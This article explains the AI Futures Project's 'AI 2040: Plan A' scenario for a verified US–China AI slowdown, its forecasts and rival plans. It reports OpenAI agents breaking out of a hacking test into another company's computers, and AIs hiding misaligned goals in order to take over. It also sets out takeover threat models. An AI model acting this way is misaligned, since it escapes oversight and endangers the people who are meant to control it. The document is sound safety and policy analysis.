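# AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China slowdown of AI

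## What Plan A proposes and the ideas it rests on

The AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year policy scenario for how governments could handle the arrival of AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other, so that this kind of AI arrives in 2040. The group wrote at launch that such AI would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

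Six people signed the scenario: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, though press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. Ryuta Hamamoto, a Japanese business consultant, describes the division of labour in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), based on the site's credits. Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas and wrote a large share of the main text. Dean researched the inspection methods and modelled compute and the economy, Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Lifland managed the work and wrote several supplements. The blogger Scott Alexander contributed some passages but left his name off, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely, as he explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

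The main text runs to 90 pages as a PDF, with chapters from 2027 to 2040. Short branches from the 2029 chapter show what happens if the US president sabotages China's AI projects, uses America's lead for safety work, races ahead, or halts frontier AI altogether. Seventeen supplements, including a list of frequently asked questions, contain most of the supporting analysis, such as how inspectors would find hidden chips, how fast the economy might grow, and who should get which parts of space. The group added a one-page summary for policymakers on 9 September. It was still correcting the text late that month, so it helps to date any figure quoted from the scenario.

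### The vocabulary

Compute means the chips and processing power that AI runs on. The scenario measures it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. At the scenario's prices, 10,000 of them cost about $100 million. Nearly everything in Plan A depends on compute, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas for better algorithms.

Companies use compute in two ways. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, as when Anthropic uses thousands of chips to produce a new version of Claude. Inference means running the finished model, as when someone asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula. Plan A halts, inspects and publishes training, while inference for customers continues in private. The two can overlap, since an AI agent doing AI research is also running inference. Kokotajlo would separate them by location. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview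 *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he described training data centres whose activity logs anyone could read, and separate inference data centres that serve customers.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An example of failed alignment came in the month of the scenario's release, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a separate company, without being asked to. Kokotajlo guessed that the system was obsessed with scoring highly. He expects worse failures as companies give AIs longer jobs, because an AI pursuing a year's profits can go wrong on a much larger scale than one pursuing a test score.

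Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In Kokotajlo's military example, such a system would design new weapons, run the factories that build them and tell the generals how to fight, and a government might eventually decide it no longer needed the generals.

An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that occurs once AI systems do AI research themselves, because better AIs do faster research, which produces better AIs. In the scenario's racing branch, Hamamoto reports, AI software research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030, 25 times by the middle of that year, and 10,000 times in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. The launch post gives a slightly earlier date for superintelligence, 2030. A year of research at today's speed would take about ten weeks at 5 times that speed and less than an hour at 10,000 times. These are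 the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, and the case for an agreement depends heavily on them. If the same speedup took ten years without any intervention, Plan A would have far less to offer.

### Five problems

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team worries most about five problems, and the scenario's site has a supplement titled *How Plan A Solves Our 5 Biggest Problems*.

Loss of control is his top concern. In a race, he expects companies to rely on AIs that other AIs designed a week earlier, doing research so complicated that people depend on the AIs to summarise it. Under those conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that the AIs would turn on their makers. Ordinary testing could miss the cases that matter most, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it has them and hide this until it no longer needs to.

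Another concern is concentration of power. If one to three companies own the AIs that do most of the world's work, a few people can secretly choose what those AIs value. Kokotajlo pointed to an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to help choose between a better-paid job and one the user felt more passionate about. Claude was slightly more likely to favour the better-paid job when the employer was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. Kokotajlo worries about the effect a similar bias could have across millions of conversations before an election if nobody could prove it existed.

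Superintelligence could also lead to war between great powers. The first country to reach it could dominate the others economically and militarily, and the others would expect this. Kokotajlo asks his listeners to imagine being Vladimir Putin as Russian jobs go to American companies and he increasingly fears that AI will soon find a way to counter Russia's nuclear weapons.

Mass unemployment ranks fourth. He expects AI to put nearly all jobs at risk, and he worries that people would lose political influence as well as income, since a government that no longer needs its citizens as workers or soldiers has less reason to look after them. Misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states ranks last, because he thinks defenders with more money and better AIs can mostly cope. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because a single attacker with a good enough pathogen might beat any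 defence.

### Four principles

Plan A has four principles. The first is to buy time. Governments forbid intelligence explosions and let AI improve at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. This mainly addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design, and he doesn't believe the few months a race would allow are enough for those delays.

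Under total research transparency, AI companies publish how they train their models and what their research finds. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. She calls transparency its "beating heart" because it is how the countries would learn what they need to ban. To a first approximation, she writes, everyone would see whatever any AI researcher can see. Customers' conversations and model weights stay private; Kokotajlo described the rule to Axios as "everything but the model weights". Outside scientists could then check a company's safety work, which helps with control, and look for loyalties that a chief executive or a president had secretly built into a model.

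The plan also aims to diffuse AI broadly, so that dozens of companies in many countries reach roughly the same level. Kokotajlo says this mostly follows from slow progress and published research, which let companies that are behind catch up. Diffusion reduces the risk of monopoly and should make war less likely by narrowing the gap that rival states fear. But it also makes misuse harder to prevent, because a criminal or terrorist might get capable AI from any of the companies that have it. The authors' ranking of the problems suggests which of these aims they would put first.

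The last principle is to keep progress reversible. The world goes on building chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo thinks the race would restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times the compute, and would go faster than if there had never been an agreement. The countries therefore arrange to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. They also steer progress towards bigger training runs and away from cleverer algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

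The principles depend on one another, as the group found when it ran the idea as a role-playing game. In one recent game, the players limited compute but skipped the transparency. Few researchers could work with the AIs, and after several years alignment had hardly advanced. A new administration then lifted the limits, the race resumed and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. That is thin evidence, but it illustrates the reasoning behind Plan A that slowing down helps only if people use the time.

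The four principles do little for people who lose their jobs, so the scenario adds a citizen's dividend, a regular payment to every citizen from the proceeds of automation. As Alexander describes it, the countries also guard against dangerous uses of advanced technology by confining AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them monitor. Each country regulates its own companies, watches what the others do, and argues, bargains or threatens when it sees something alarming. The plan doesn't create a world regulator, and Kokotajlo says the belief that he wants a single global authority is the misconception that frustrates him most.

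### The timeline and its two pauses

In the scenario's first years, AI agents spread through the workplace, and by the 2028 election AI is the biggest issue in American politics. The new president has to decide how to respond. The main dates on the Plan A path are listed below.

| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China reach an agreement, most other countries join, and all new training stops |
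| January 2030 | Training resumes in the open, at a pace set by the Consortium, the group of cooperating states |
| Early 2030s | Companies scale AI up quickly, under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops further increases in capability |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, people hand much of the control to AIs they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows |

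The table contains two pauses, which short accounts of the plan often merge or omit. Axios' *First look* (2026), published on launch day, summarized the plan's prescription as "slow everything down" and mentioned neither pause.

According to Kokotajlo, the initial training pause lasts about six months to give inspectors time to set up their equipment. It applies only to new training, so people can keep using existing AI models. The pause ends once each side can check on the other.

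Expert-level AIs are approaching the point where guards and monitoring can no longer contain them, so the Consortium pauses at that level while researchers, most of them AIs, work on alignment. Kokotajlo loosely placed this pause in the late 2030s, but the scenario covers it in its 2035 chapter. He doubts that people working alone would solve alignment even in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest, expert-level AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than humans, could do it in a few years. If they fail, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

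The slowdown is also relative. Between the two pauses, AI keeps improving and companies keep deploying it, and in the authors' model the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. Kokotajlo concedes that the label is confusing, because he is advocating a pause in some sense but very much not in another.

### What the authors recommend and what they predict

Plan A is partly a recommendation, as its name suggests. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), aimed for predictive accuracy and told readers it was not a recommendation. Plan A recommends adopting the plan, though its authors say plainly that they don't expect this to happen. It also predicts what would follow from adoption, including the growth figures and the political upheaval.

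Objections therefore fall into two kinds. One is that Washington and Beijing would never sign such an agreement, and the authors largely agree. Kokotajlo thinks that a major deal with China, a real slowdown by the companies and total research transparency are all unlikely, with transparency probably the least likely. The other objection disputes a forecast, holding that the economy wouldn't grow by half in a year even if the two governments did sign. The forecasters have some track record. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. But one good year is weak evidence that they can forecast the 2030s, especially in a world that has taken a step they think improbable.

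The line between recommendation and prediction is unclear in places, and Kokotajlo admits that the group could have marked it better. The group tries to sort the claims in a supplement on the plan's assumptions, and his rule of thumb is to read everything outside the main recommendations as prediction. The citizen's dividend is partly a recommendation and partly a prediction. The group wants a dividend, with part of it going abroad, but in the scenario foreigners receive far less than Americans because the group thinks a US government would choose that. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

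The group writes its policy as a story in order to test it, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer describes in detail a plausible future in which the policy succeeds, and the test is where the writer gets stuck. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. Larsen writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and he would like people to try. Alexander treats the scenario as a minimum standard for judging whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome.

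Alexander openly describes a gap in this test. The writers had America make only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits it. The scenario can therefore be used to test whether China would have reason to accept an offer, or whether a cheater could get far on hidden chips, but not whether an American president would make the offer or the next one would stand by it.

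## From AI 2027 to Plan A, April 2025 to July 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly in response to its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* forecasts, in story form, how AI companies might get from the chatbots of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that focuses on building AIs that can do AI research, and DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor. By March 2027 OpenBrain's AIs outperform its best programmers, and over the following months they take over the research as well. In the autumn, staff find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is hiding goals of its own. The plot then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to DeepCent, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, and the AIs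 eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. Its superintelligence follows instructions, but a small committee of executives and officials gives them and ends up with enormous power.

The authors presented this as one path among many. In the story, the AIs come to value gaining resources, and other things that help with almost any goal, for their own sake. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving this motive perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

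Neither ending was a recommendation, which became a common complaint even though the authors had only set out to predict. The AI Futures Project now summarizes the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and offers Plan A as what should happen instead.

### Which predictions held

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the events of 2025 with its scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated how fast each measurable quantity was moving relative to the scenario, with 100 percent meaning exactly on schedule. The combined figure was about 65 percent. A plain average of the fifteen predictions would have given 75 percent, but seven were about compute, and the group didn't want one category to count for so much.

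AI 2027 overestimated test scores. It had AIs solving 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at a rate of about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The AI Futures Project put the actual gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead. The group also decided that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of that period.

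The comparison for AI time horizons depends on which of the group's curves a reader uses. METR measures an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Progress was 66 percent as fast as in the graph the group first published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central run of the group's April 2025 model, progress was slightly ahead of schedule.

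Outside reviewers were split. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found that the mid-2025 predictions were mostly correct and that reality was about a month behind, but noted that these predictions were the easiest to check. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had worked on the original timeline, had always expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Six months on, it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had answered a question about the bottlenecks for AI agents with "Actually making it work." Coding agents then improved quickly. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year.

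Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 percent. They thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very close to what happened. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, Beijing merges its AI projects and makes acquiring compute a priority, but they saw no sign of either. The companies' security was also worse than predicted. The error about China probably matters more for Plan A than the benchmark scores do, because an agreement in 2029 requires China's leaders to take superintelligence seriously by then.

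### How the dates moved

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence, and their medians were somewhat later, but many people took the title *AI 2027* to mean that the group expected superintelligence in that year. A median can be later than the most likely year because few years remain before 2027, while the rest of the probability is spread over decades after it. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030. The group added a note about this to the website in November 2025 and published a longer correction in January 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* describes the correction as a response to misreporting in the media.

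The group's forecast dates moved later for a while. In December 2025 it released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AIs speed up research less before they can do all of the coding.

The timelines soon got shorter again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Automated coding here means the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's time horizons were growing faster than either had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. When Plan A came out in July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of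 AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview.

The August update added a method simple enough to do by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and full automation at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. The weak point is the data behind the doubling time, which relies on surveys of Anthropic's own staff. They may well overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant bias would distort the trend in uplift less than its level.

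### How the group wrote Plan A

For a year, the AI Futures Project spent most of its time on the scenario. The authors talked to experts at the major American AI companies, to policymakers and to national security specialists, and ran role-playing games known as tabletop exercises. *AI 2027* had followed a similar process, with about 25 exercises and comments from over 100 people.

The authors wrote AI 2027 forwards, one period at a time, without aiming for any particular outcome. After reaching an ending, they scrapped the scenario and started again. Plan A had to end well because the group was recommending it, and writers who need a happy ending will be tempted to accept doubtful steps. Scenario scrutiny should make such steps easier to spot.

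The authors also think so few people in AI policy write this way because working through their own favourite policy in detail may expose embarrassing problems, while doing the same for a rival's policy is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. They compare forecasting a world with near-superhuman AI to planning for World War 3, but think it is still worth trying, much as the US military games out a war over Taiwan in great detail. They ask critics to judge Plan A against other existing plans and not against "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". That seems a fair way to compare plans, but it doesn't show how likely Plan A is to work, because one detailed success shows that the plan's parts can work together but is little evidence of how often they would.

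### Why superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal

The scenario uses definite dates because it is a story, but its authors think AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. The 2030 date for a world without an agreement fits the forecasts they held around the time of publication. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Adding one to two years to Kokotajlo's late-2028 median for automated research gives a date between late 2029 and late 2030.

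The grading exercise had pointed to a similar period. *AI 2027* fits the whole takeoff into 2027. At 65 percent of that speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, the estimate became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The same people produced both estimates with the same model, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

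The length of the takeoff depends on what slows AI research once people no longer do it. In August the group began to account for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, and so judged very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead allowed for other steps that must happen in sequence, and gave a 25 percent chance that these would stretch the takeoff to at least six months. Lifland adjusted toward a faster takeoff because AIs would also be designing and producing better chips. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

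### Evidence from late 2026

The biggest challenge to the 2030 date came from METR, whose findings suggest that 2030 is too late. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a team there studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

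Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the speedup in progress to estimate how much faster researchers are working. Better models come from better methods and more training compute. Compute growth doesn't explain the speedup, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at that pace, and Cotra guesses that researchers now work closer to ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Her naive extrapolation, which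 assumes the speedup keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4 percent. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations give arrival dates for the AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. They wrote the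 post in a hurry and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

That is a large revision to base mainly on one company, especially since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

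In response to METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. The cause then was a new kind of training, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and nobody credited coding agents. Anthropic may instead have got the same one-time boost a year later. The combined frontier hasn't sped up fourfold, which fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also gives it some support, because the 2024 jump showed up on three measures but not on a fourth that companies hadn't been training for. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what keeps Anthropic's progress fast now. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

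OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. The improvement is rapid, but an AI that fails at most half-day tasks is some way from replacing a research team. OpenAI also expects overall progress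 to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of ordinary human research. If so, the decline should slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

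Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broad capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

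Plan A's schedule is more fragile than its 2030 date. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and the takeoff lasts one to two years, superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2029, possibly before the presidents in the scenario have signed any agreement. Lifland and colleagues have reached the same conclusion and now want the whole industry to pause before governments negotiate.

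## The five plans and the "least bad" label

In Mowshowitz's summary in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the candidates in the scenario's 2028 presidential election compete with bold agendas for dealing with AI. In 2029 the winner has to carry one of them out.

The government has already had several frights, which Alexander calls "Mythos moments" in *Introducing Plan A*, after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew an unusually forceful response from the White House in 2026. Officials realise they can't control the situation while the race goes on. But analysts keep telling them that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks its five plans cover the main ways a president could respond, including doing very little.

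Under Plan A, the president gets China to slow down too, on terms that each side can check without trusting the other.

Under Plan B, America sabotages rival AI projects, especially China's, to gain time. The AI training company SmarterX describes the plan as a US-led coalition against China. Sabotage only lengthens America's lead, so somebody still has to use the extra time well. A Chinese government under attack would also have good reason to hide its chips and retaliate, which would make a later agreement harder.

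In Plan C, "burn the lead," the leading American developers stop just short of superintelligence and use their head start for safety work. Mowshowitz compares it to *AI 2027* with a bit more awareness of the danger. *AI 2040* doubts that the leading developer would be far ahead, or that it would choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project's grading of 2025 supports the first doubt, because it put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

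Plan D is to race. Mowshowitz thinks the United States was on this path before Mythos and mostly still is. If the race continues, the authors don't expect people to keep effective control as the AIs become superintelligent. Even if alignment works, they expect serious trouble, because for some months a tiny group, or one person, would control the world's only superintelligences. The AIs would offer their owners various options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The authors suspect that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and go ahead anyway, perhaps because each thinks a rival would be worse.

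Plan S halts frontier AI altogether. Its supporters differ on how to use the time. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) mentions research on alignment or on raising human intelligence, and measures to "fortify" a pause so that it can last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project sympathises with a halt but doesn't recommend it, because it thinks a halt would be unstable and hard to win support for.

### What "least bad" means

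The AI Futures Project subtitled its launch post "The least bad plan we currently know of". The modest wording reflects the group's own estimates. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual Plan A authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also think that the agreement, once signed, has a roughly 48 percent chance of breaking down or losing much of its force in its first decade.

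Together, these figures imply about a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt Plan A and still have it in good order ten years later. The scenario needs the agreement to last slightly longer, from 2029 to 2040. The chance of success may differ somewhat from this estimate, because an impaired agreement might still have provided several useful years, and an intact one could end with AIs that nobody has managed to align.

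In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), one of Plan A's authors, had estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his best plan and 75 percent under his worst. His plan letters don't exactly match the scenario's. In his Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on alignment, then hands the work over to AIs quickly and perhaps clumsily. In his Plan D, the company gives a small internal team a limited amount of compute for safety. His Plan E, the 75 percent case, has almost no effort dedicated to safety.

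Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover under his Plan A at 7 percent, a level of risk that would be intolerable for almost any other technology. This estimate and those for the other plans are one forecaster's judgement about events with no precedent. They favour Plan A only because he thinks the alternatives are much worse, but he concluded in 2025 that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, since the staff and leaders of AI companies could act on those without waiting for governments.

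That advice is consistent with signing Plan A about nine months later. A plan can be the best one available and still be a poor use of additional effort if it is very unlikely to happen. Greenblatt still thinks Plan A is unlikely, but in a comment that Mowshowitz collected, he called it worth pushing for, partly because a badly executed version would still help. He thinks inspection and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan.

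Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy depends on. He is right that the story offers little evidence that Washington would adopt the plan. But the same objection applies to most of the alternatives. A halt requires more of governments than a slowdown does, and Plan C requires whoever is winning the race to stop just before the end. Only Plan D requires no change in attitude, and the authors reject it because of the outcome they expect.

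### A slowdown or a halt

AI 2040 recommends asking China for a slowdown rather than a complete stop, even though the danger of superintelligence is an argument for stopping. It does so mainly because agreements break down. A halt would require people to give up the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasted, and they would get nothing in return during that time. Under Plan A, AI keeps advancing and people receive a dividend from the proceeds, which gives governments and voters a reason to keep to the agreement.

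Alexander cites past arms control agreements. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023. They expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments should get what they want out of an AI agreement within a decade or two, because otherwise the world may end up back where it started.

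These precedents support a deadline more than they support Plan A in particular. An agreement as fragile as the Iranian one would end before Plan A achieved much, while one as durable as START would leave time for a long halt.

Alexander's other reasons against a halt are stronger. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train now may later need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Once anyone could train a dangerous AI on a few hidden, scattered supercomputers, countries could no longer verify an agreement. Preventing this entirely might take authoritarian-looking controls or a general slowdown of the economy. A country might also train an AI in secret during the halt. A longer halt would also delay AI's help against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. Alexander thinks this last reason allows a somewhat longer delay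 than the others do, but still decades rather than centuries.

Supporters of a halt would deal with improving hardware by dismantling the industry that makes it. Governments could destroy many existing AI chips, close the most advanced factories and scrap the machines that print the smallest circuits. Only a few companies make these machines, so inspectors might find it easier to stop new ones from being built than to police new algorithms. The AI Futures Project has conceded that this could be as good as Plan A, or better, but worries that it would make cheating more valuable. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little if everyone else had far more compute and better AI, but if everyone else had stopped, it could improve its algorithms for ten years and get close to superintelligence while diplomats were still negotiating how to restart.

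Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He disagrees with the authors more about alignment than about politics. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like modern methods, and he expects people to ignore that answer and continue.

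He still wouldn't call an attempt at Plan A hopeless, because working on it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". An unusually competent and lucky humanity could heed the warnings and stop. Plan A allows for this, since its second pause can continue indefinitely if researchers fail to solve alignment. But companies and governments might not keep the pause going. By then they would have spent several years getting rich from AI, and they would be inclined to believe people who say the problem is nearly solved.

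The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how hard alignment is. The pseudonymous critic Topynate pointed out, and Mowshowitz agrees, that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need an agreement but easy enough to solve before the agreement breaks down. If solving it takes a few months, Plan C might be enough. If it takes fifty years, Plan A only postpones the disaster, and the case for a halt becomes much stronger. Raymond Arnold, another writer on LessWrong, has emphasised the question of how long such an agreement would hold.

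### MIRI's draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows what a halt might look like in law. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, and the draft sets no target year for this.

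The proposed limits are strict. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, well below common estimates of what it took to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Countries would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

Much of the treaty resembles Plan A. Both proposals start with the US and China, assume that the two governments don't trust each other, and rely on counting chips. They differ most on research. Plan A has companies publish their methods so that everyone can check them, whereas the treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Publication is a serious risk if a single clever idea could allow superintelligence to be built with far less computing power, because a published algorithm can't be recalled. But a ban would be hard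 to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than they can find a few researchers with an idea.

The treaty's drafters start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They acknowledge that experts disagree with its conclusion and that many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They also admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

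The tools for counting chips and monitoring data centres would serve either proposal. Earlier in 2025, two of the treaty's drafters had argued for building an "off switch" first (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally) and introducing a halt later. A government could begin that work before choosing between Plan A and Plan S.

### Other ways to slow down

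Some rival plans also aim to slow AI down but change who acts first or what they restrict. Rodriguez and Cox, for example, report Kokotajlo's later view that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to join. This would let an American president act before Beijing had agreed. It would also raise the concern about China that Plan A was designed to address, unless the domestic rules were mild or China accepted the invitation quickly.

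GPU arms control would limit the supply of GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, much more tightly than Plan A does, while leaving researchers free to improve algorithms. A supporter at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of Plan A's authors considers it one of about five plans that are competitive with the scenario's version. Regulators would have less to do because they wouldn't have to judge which research is dangerous, but the plan would give up much of the growth that Plan A uses to keep countries interested.

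A single international project would do the most to end the race, because the leading countries would do all frontier development together and no company would have a competitor to beat. But a group that controlled the only project could use it to seize power, and outsiders would have no comparable AI with which to check the project's work. Plan A therefore spreads development among dozens of companies, although this leaves many more developers to monitor.

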